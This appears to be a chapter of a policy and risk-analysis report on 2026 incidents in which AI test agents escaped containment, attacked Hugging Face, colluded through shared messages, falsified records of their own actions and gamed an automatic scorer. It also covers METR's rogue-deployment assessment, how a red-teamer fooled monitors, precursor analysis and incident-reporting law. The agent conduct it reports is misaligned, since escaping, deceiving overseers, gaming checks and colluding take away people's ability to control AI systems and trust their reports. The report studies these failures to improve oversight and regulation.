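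An exact rerun of the July incident would be difficult. The incident involved more than a thousand interacting agents, and Hugging Face has since changed the systems they attacked. Investigators would need a safe imitation of the internet, which the agents might recognise, as Trajectory's agents did. They would also need the research model. OpenAI has locked it away but not deleted it, so a smaller experiment may still be possible, such as giving the model the same tasks with and without messages from other agents. This would test one of the three factors in OpenAI's explanation, but it could not prove what any particular agent would have done in July.

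## Did assessments made before the 2026 incidents foresee them, and how should incidents revise them?

To avoid hindsight bias, a test of foresight should use only documents written before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The most useful documents come from METR and OpenAI. These documents described the agents' motives fairly well, but OpenAI underestimated the danger of its own tests, and the documents did not predict how the agents would work together.

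### METR's warning in May

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents inside AI companies could escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. The report focused on rogue deployments, in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

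According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

METR assessed ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. METR assessed motive by collecting real incidents. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to finish it.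 Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken drastic action to gain lasting power.

METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR concluded that the best models would find it very hard to defeat monitors that read their reasoning, because they needed to reason in words to do hard tasks.

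Much of this fits what happened in July. The agents had impossible tasks, and they broke the rules to get a good score rather than to gain lasting power. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within about a day of noticing suspicious activity on its systems. But this only weakly supports METR's claim about hiding, because the agents had been trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators.

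The July incident was also not quite a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, but did not know what they were doing. A search for unauthorised agents could therefore have missed the problem.

METR also argued that periodic assessments of a whole company looked more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. The July attack strongly supports that argument. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so an assessment triggered by a release would never have covered that model.

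METR's main conclusions are hard to score because they use words such as "plausibly" instead of probabilities. "Plausibly" could mean a 30% chance or a 3% chance, and if the event happens, a forecaster who said 30% deserves more credit than one who said 3%.

### What OpenAI had covered

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, also from May, listed loss of control as one of four categories of risk. OpenAI defined this to include evading a developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Agents that escaped a test and copied another company's private code nearly fit that description. But the framework applied mainly to models OpenAI had released. It covered internal models only "in some cases", for risks that came from getting around oversight.

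The framework's three tiers for loss of control describe what a single model can do, and none covers hundreds of copies sharing their discoveries. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection, and at the third, it can gather resources while people try to stop it.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework had a different gap. Apart from securing the model itself, it required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, so it did not require them for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The framework's first version, from 2023, mentioned "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers outside its listed categories, but the 2025 version dropped the explicit reference.

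OpenAI's clearest mistake was in how it ranked the risks of its own activities. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring before July focused on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning. The company thought these carried the highest risk because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI did not monitor every other run that used tools, and the attack came from one of those other runs, a test of hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

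The ranking was understandable, since a test in a closed environment should be safer than work on live systems. But the hacking tests removed the usual filters and told agents to attack software, so their safety depended almost entirely on the environment staying closed.

| Part of the July incident | Assessment before July | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke rules when tasks were hard or impossible | METR found that agents did this routinely | Listed and rated about right |
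| OpenAI traced the attack soon after it began investigating | METR thought agents could not hide a large operation from an active investigation | Listed and rated about right, but barely tested |
| The danger came from a closed test | OpenAI gave priority to monitoring training and staff use | Listed but rated too low |
| Hundreds of agents shared methods and took risks for the group | OpenAI described only what single models could do | Not listed in OpenAI's tiers |
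| Agents attacked another company to learn how their test was scored | Neither METR's summary nor OpenAI's framework described this route | Not listed |

The fourth row needs a qualification. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy group's account of METR's May report, notes that METR had also warned of "collusion" between AI systems. METR had therefore identified the general danger, although its summary did not mention the message board or the large teams.

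How much anyone foresaw depends on how closely a prediction has to match what happened. A prediction as broad as "agents may escape and hack something" covers the whole incident, but no document could have predicted every step. A practical test is whether a description would have led someone to add the right barrier. An engineer would not learn from a general warning about collusion that agents could leave messages in a store of software packages.

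A company that notices small problems first may still fail to prevent larger ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, described cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes if a developer can withdraw its model, because people would probably notice small cases before large ones. It was about misuse by customers, but the same hope applied to OpenAI's own tests. Staff did notice agents using message boards in May and June, but the tests continued.

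### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the METR and Redwood Research inquiry, wrote afterwards that she had been very wrong about five things when it began, even though OpenAI had already disclosed the attack. For example, she had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, when in fact hundreds worked together. She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be a garbled account of something innocent. She had also expected the agents to be looking for the answers to their tasks, but most of them were trying to learn about the scorer.

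The other two surprises were that agents altered records of their own actions and that they helped one another to their own detriment. Some agents had to risk failing their own tasks to learn how the scorer worked. Agents pressed one another to accept these "sacrifices", and several volunteers ended their runs early.

Cotra did not publish these expectations in advance, so nobody can check them. But hindsight bias would tend to make her understate her surprise, which makes her list more believable. The list also shows that even someone who studies these risks and knew an attack had happened underestimated its scale.

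She compared the July incident with the typical cheating publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. On that comparison, she thought it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expected that within six months agents would be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, which might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring.

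This goes well beyond what the events of July can establish. There is no agreed scale for measuring half of a takeover, and one large jump doesn't show when the next will come. Cotra also acknowledged that the July agents were not trying very hard to hide from people.

Some readers of her essay were less surprised. One suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that messages, concealment and influence over the scorer were useful ways to do it. This explanation fits METR's findings from May and makes the incident look more predictable. But it offers little reassurance about the next one, because developers will keep giving agents hard tasks. The limited damage at Hugging Face does not show that the incident was minor either, because it could have been luck.

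### Revising a number

After an incident, the simplest change to a risk model is to update one of its probabilities. Suppose a company tests its agents in large batches, called campaigns, and wants to know in what fraction of campaigns an agent escapes. Before the first campaign, it assigns a 90% probability to a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 10% probability to a rate of 1 in 20. It then runs ten campaigns, and an agent escapes in one of them.

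If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of exactly one failure in ten campaigns is 10 × p × (1 − p)⁹. That comes to about 1% if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 31.5% if the rate is 1 in 20. Bayes' rule weights each of these by the company's earlier confidence:

P(1 in 20 | one failure) = (0.1 × 0.315) ÷ (0.1 × 0.315 + 0.9 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.78

The company should now be about 78% confident in the higher rate. Its overall estimate of the chance that the next campaign fails rises from about 1 in 170 to about 1 in 26.

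A single failure has a large effect because it would have been very unlikely at the lower rate. Clean campaigns change the estimate much more slowly, and the company would need another 69 in a row to bring its confidence in the higher rate back down to 10%. It would probably also repair the fault after the first failure, so the repaired system would need its own record.

The calculation needs a complete count of failures and campaigns. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleged in a November lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. If that is right, an estimate based only on the July attack would leave out most of the failures. But even a correct count of 80 would not give a rate, because nobody could tell whether the incidents came from a thousand runs or a million.

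### Adding a branch

Suppose the company's event tree has only one path after an escape, in which the agent probes a stranger's website, the owner complains, and dealing with the complaint costs $10,000. With the revised failure rate, the expected loss is about $390 per campaign.

The investigators then find that the escaped agent left instructions in a shared folder and that hundreds of other agents followed them. No branch of the tree covers this. Even if the company raised the chance of an escape to 100%, the tree would still not show a loss above $10,000.

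The company therefore needs to add a branch to the tree for escapes that spread. Suppose it estimates that one escape in five would spread and that each of these would cost $5 million. The expected loss per campaign would then be close to $40,000, about a hundred times higher than before. The best remedy may also change. With the old tree, the company could only try to stop the first escape or limit what one agent did. It might now give each agent a separate folder, which would not prevent the first escape but would stop the other agents from learning about it.

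The new branch may also belong in other risk models. If agents can share instructions during tests, they might do so in training or while working for staff. The modeller has to look for shared folders in those settings too.

An unlisted event is also evidence that the list may be missing others. The estimate for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category relied on a record free of unlisted events, and one has now occurred. The estimate should therefore be higher than before the incident, even after the modeller adds this scenario to the list.

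Bayes' rule shifts confidence among the scenarios that the modeller has written down, so it can't add a missing one. Someone has to read the logs to find it.

### Measuring a near miss

Precursor analysis estimates how close an incident came to disaster by putting the event into a risk model and asking what else would have had to go wrong. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has done this for decades through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Hal Lewis's panel recommended such analysis in its 1978 review of the *Reactor Safety Study*, and the NRC set up the programme after Three Mile Island.

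A precursor is an event or condition at a nuclear plant that could damage the reactor core if combined with further failures, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts find and measure precursors. They start with 100 to 200 plant reports each year and screen out about 85%. For each remaining report, they adjust that plant's risk model to match what happened.

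If something has upset the reactor's normal operation, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst treats that event as certain and calculates the chance that core damage would follow. If equipment was broken but had not yet been needed, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Analysts pay special attention to faults that overlap. For example, if one of two backup generators was broken for a month without anyone knowing, and the other was out for maintenance for five of those days, the plant had no working backup generator for those five days.

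| Chance of core damage, or increase in that chance | NRC's category |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1 million | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

The threshold for counting an event as a precursor can be higher for events that disrupt the reactor's operation, so that routine shutdowns don't qualify. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

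Some significant precursors did almost no harm. In 1994, operators at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas carried out two incompatible operations at once and drained 9,200 gallons of water from the reactor's cooling system. They recognised the problem immediately and closed a valve, and the remaining water warmed by only 7°F. The NRC still estimated the chance of core damage at about 3 in 1,000.

The same method works for an invented AI near miss. An agent escapes from a test and reaches the system that sends software updates to the company's customers. It tries to send a harmful update, but an automatic check blocks it. If the check had missed it, the update would still have needed an employee's approval. Suppose the check fails 1 time in 10, the employee wrongly approves 1 harmful update in 20, and the two fail independently. The chance that the update would have reached customers was:

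1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200

That is well above the NRC's line for a significant precursor, although the NRC set that line for reactor damage, and AI developers would have to choose their own. If the company had ten such near misses every year, the chance of at least one harmful update would be about 5% a year. A risk model that put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would need correcting. The NRC similarly uses its programme as a "partial check" on the accident scenarios that its risk models predict.

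The other calculation can reveal danger before any agent escapes. Suppose someone accidentally left the automatic check off during 20 test campaigns, each with a 4% chance of an escape that led to one attempt. The chance of a harmful update across all 20 campaigns would have been about 3.9%, compared with 0.4% with the check on. The company should investigate even if every campaign went well.

These results depend on the accuracy of the barrier estimates. If the employee usually trusts what the automatic check passes, the two barriers will tend to fail together, and the chance that both fail could be as high as 1 in 20. Agents can also make many attempts. If 100 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets past both barriers rises from 1 in 200 to about 39%. The NRC's programme gives little guidance on agents that look for ways around a barrier, because they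 behave more like intruders than failing pumps, and the programme excludes security-related reports.

NRC analysts also begin with a risk model of each plant and a clear definition of the accident they want to prevent. For the Hugging Face attack, an analyst would first have to choose a worse outcome to consider, such as agents tampering with AI models that other companies download. METR's agreement with OpenAI had ruled out such questions.

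### What the developers changed

OpenAI made some changes that clearly followed from the July attack. It explained in August that it had immediately paused runs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then required stronger isolation, so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also made monitoring compulsory for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. These changes correct the earlier ranking, which had given tests a lower priority.

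OpenAI's reasons for rewriting the Preparedness Framework are less clear. The August announcement cites both the attack and the separate evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. According to Axios, OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. The rewrite may have been overdue anyway, because the old text no longer suited OpenAI's models.

It was also unclear who would do the work. The Next Web reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

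By November, OpenAI was saying that the attack showed it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape and to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. The communication exercise adds a new failure path to the company's tests and a new estimate of how often its environments fail.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay shows that earlier detection was possible, but OpenAI designed the system after studying the attack, so it should do well on those records.

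An incident in September was a better test, because nobody had planned it. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring had improved but isolation had failed again, so a risk modeller should lower the estimate of how long an escape goes unnoticed, without assuming that escapes have become rare.

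Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in September. Between the two ratings, on 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Given the timing, those incidents may have prompted the change, but more capable models could also have prompted it. Neither rating has a probability attached, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

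## What does the law require before release and after an incident?

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of these changes voluntarily and largely decided for themselves what to tell the public. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois limit that freedom or soon will. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The EU's code of practice fills in the details of the AI Act, and companies can sign it to show that they comply.

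| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Computation used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Main duties before release | Risk modelling; a report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Published safety framework; public report on each model | As in California | As in California |
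| Yearly independent audit | No, though the code usually expects outside testing | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Records to keep | Incident records, five years | Uncensored versions of published documents, five years | As in California | As in California, plus audit reports |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |

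### Duties before release

Only the European code requires risk modelling by name. Companies that sign it must examine four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and search for others. They model each risk and compare the results with limits they set in advance. They then explain to the AI Office why they consider the AI model safe enough to release, which comes close to a safety case.

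The American states let companies choose their own methods. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't require a probability, a list of scenarios or a safety case. A California State Assembly committee analysis called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

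A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to avoid precise promises. The largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of the company's yearly revenue. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publishing the frameworks lets outsiders criticise vague ones. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

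The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics. It also creates an office, paid for by the large developers, to administer the law. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office can write further rules, so New York's requirements may become more specific.

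Illinois went furthest in requiring independent checks. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, a week before Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

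The auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed the law's framework requirements. That check would not necessarily have exposed OpenAI's mistake before July of giving hacking tests a lower monitoring priority than training and staff use. An auditor could confirm that a company followed such a policy without noticing that the policy was wrong. But the Illinois auditor must also assess internal controls, and might have asked why nobody was monitoring the tests.

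### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

California law requires a developer to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the assembly hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
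| Harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

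The rule on deception does not apply to tests designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading makes the exclusion broader than the law's wording, because OpenAI designed its test to measure how well agents could exploit software flaws, and the task did not involve deceiving OpenAI.

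A lawyer could therefore argue that the attack was reportable. The agents escaped their isolation, tried to fool the scorer, and in some cases wrote false entries in records of their own actions. METR's investigators discovered those entries on a visit that began five days after Snow spoke. But the agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and the false entries METR found were small tests. The law also gives no measure of when catastrophic risk has "materially" increased, so the state had a reasonable basis for its answer.

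California's law requires a company's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, but if a model does so without hurting anyone, the company often does not have to report it. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions of a reportable incident, so their shorter deadlines would not have made the attack reportable.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, covering death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. This category fits the Hugging Face attack much better than anything in California's law because it doesn't require an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

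*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The notification does not by itself prove that the attack met the legal definition, since a company may report an incident as a precaution. Whether the Act covered the attack may also have depended on which models were involved, because the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers, but the research model behind most of the attack was not. If only the research model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report.

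### What happens after a report

OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July. If the attack had been reportable everywhere and every law had been in force, OpenAI's first reports would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. All three states also require a company to alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

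These deadlines start only when the company knows enough about an incident, so they don't make it notice one sooner. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, and a 72-hour limit would have had no effect during that time. It can also be hard to say when a company knew enough. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents communicating without permission in May and June, but had not recognised how serious it was.

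An incident report in California or New York needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Neither state requires the company to investigate the causes. A report under the European code also includes the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related near misses, and the final version is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the company does this analysis itself. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with one another.

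The states' record-keeping rules also give investigators little help. They require companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents, and in Illinois their audit reports, but not logs of what their agents did. METR lacked some records of the July attack because the agents' computers had reset. A developer could lose the same kind of evidence next year without breaking these rules.

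The three states exempt incident reports from public records laws because the reports might reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. Instead, each state will publish a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few large developers, the states may have to keep companies anonymous by leaving out details that other developers would need to find the same fault in their own systems.

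### Proposals to close the gaps

GovAI published its brief on 18 September 2026. It makes seven recommendations, and other measures already cover parts of them.

| GovAI's recommendation | Closest measure in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require companies to report near misses | Voluntary federal practices include them |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | Voluntary federal practices cover training and testing |
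| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Senator Markey's bill would create an investigation board |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Federal practices call for logs that are hard to alter |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Federal practices ask developers to preserve evidence |
| Test legal protection for companies that report early and honestly | Senator Markey's bill would allow anonymised near-miss reports |
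| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Federal practices ask for stronger controls before work resumes |

Hugging Face shut out the agents behind the July attack on 13 July, but nobody connected them to OpenAI for another week. Better identification of the agents could have shortened that delay by days. A duty to report near misses might also have alerted a regulator to the message boards before the attack, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised them as a near miss.

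A rule requiring developers to report near misses needs a limit, because developers run huge numbers of tests and could send a regulator thousands of trivial reports. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses a definition that covers any event that caused or could have caused harm. That suits a research database, but a legal duty would have to be narrower. The American nuclear regulator solves a similar problem by screening out most of the plant reports it receives.

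Whether an incident must be reported can depend on when it happens as well as how severe it is. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI is a "security-critical" field, like nuclear power, aviation and the most dangerous biological research, and recommends mandatory incident reporting after deployment. A rule limited to deployed models could have missed the July attack, which came from a test.

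In October, a White House task force on advanced AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then published practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. This counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but generally not if an outsider tricked the agent into those actions.

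This definition fits what happened in July far better than California's does, because it depends on whether a boundary failed rather than on how much damage followed. It also covers the incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted, which involved no hacking. Under the practices, developers should reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write up the lessons. But the practices are voluntary, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

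The state laws offer one way to change that. Each lets state officials recognise a federal law or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, but it breaks state law if it fails to meet those standards. Illinois would also require the federal document to include independent audits. It is uncertain whether the October practices could qualify, since they cover a different kind of incident.

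Independent investigators would need more legal power. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a five-member board that could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, reports that the board would have no power to regulate and would examine technical, organisational and systemic factors. This scope would cover the questions about management and safeguards that METR had to leave out.

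The proposed board resembles the one that investigated the Tempe crash, but it would study cybersecurity incidents rather than AI incidents in general. It would focus mainly on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so an attack on a company like Hugging Face might not qualify. The visa applications might not either, since the model only filled in a public form. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

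There is some agreement that reporting should improve. OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, but after the attack it asked the state to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had already argued that managing these risks depends on getting useful information to the right organisations in time. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

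### Rules before harm or liability after it

Frameworks, audits and reporting duties are meant to prevent a disaster. The alternative is liability, which leaves developers free to act but makes them pay for any harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Regulation has an advantage when a company couldn't afford to pay for the harm, or might never be sued. Both advantages apply to frontier AI, which is one reason the choice between liability and regulation is hard to settle.

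Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its average loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would prevent more harm than it cost, but the company would lose money by paying for it. Money also can't compensate people who are killed, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court to hear the case.

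The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents to reflect the disaster that could have happened. If an accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning into the trillion-dollar disaster, the court could add $100 million, which the company can afford. Developers would then pay for extreme risks while there was still time to reduce them.

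The 1 in 10,000 figure is hard to estimate. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the extra damages should be $10 billion. A court would have to do the same kind of precursor analysis as nuclear regulators, but without their detailed risk models, and each side would hire experts to argue for a different number. Weil's proposal also works only if a smaller accident happens first and someone sues over it.

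Liability may also discourage companies from looking for risks. In a negligence case, a developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care, so evidence of what it knew is important. If its tests show that agents escape in one run out of a hundred and it continues anyway, the test report could become the best evidence against it. Hoefer makes the same point about incident reports, which are most useful for preventing the next accident when they set out exactly what failed and what engineers knew.

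Supporters of liability can answer that courts also consider what a careful company *should* have known, so refusing to test may be negligent. This argument works best where the industry has agreed on which tests a careful company runs, and frontier AI has few settled standards. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, removes more of the advantage of not knowing about a risk. It gives the company good reason to find cheap ways to prevent harm, though the company still has a reason to hide an accident from possible victims.

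Reporting duties can have the same effect. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file. The legal protection that GovAI wants to test could ease the fear of lawsuits, and it need not shelter careless companies. US law bars people from using transport investigators' accident reports in damages lawsuits, but victims can still sue and gather their own evidence. Lawsuits can also uncover things that reporting rules miss. The California attorney general's November case against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents involving a loss of control, many more than the company had described in its report on the July attack.

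The main argument against rules written in advance is that legislators will prepare for the wrong scenario, and California's experience supports it. Its legislators wrote a definition around deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, and within a year the best-known AI incident involved none of them. Limits based on computation may also become outdated. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) notes that California's limit of 10²⁶ operations matches one in a 2023 presidential order, while the EU's is ten times lower. Neither limit reflects what an agent can do with its tools. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and adapt its strategy as it spread.

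California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a similar argument when he vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He wrote that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July attack. Nobody can test that now, and people are judging the veto in hindsight. But the veto left the state with less information about developers' safety practices when the attack happened.

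The Carnegie report describes this as an evidence dilemma: acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, with companies designing their own safeguards and government checking their claims. A rule that requires companies to search for hazards and report surprises can be useful even if legislators wrongly predict the next accident, but it works less well if it defines reportable surprises too narrowly.

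All three state laws provide for yearly advice on possible revisions. The New York and Illinois laws call for the agencies that receive incident reports to recommend any changes to the law each year. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and yearly after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.
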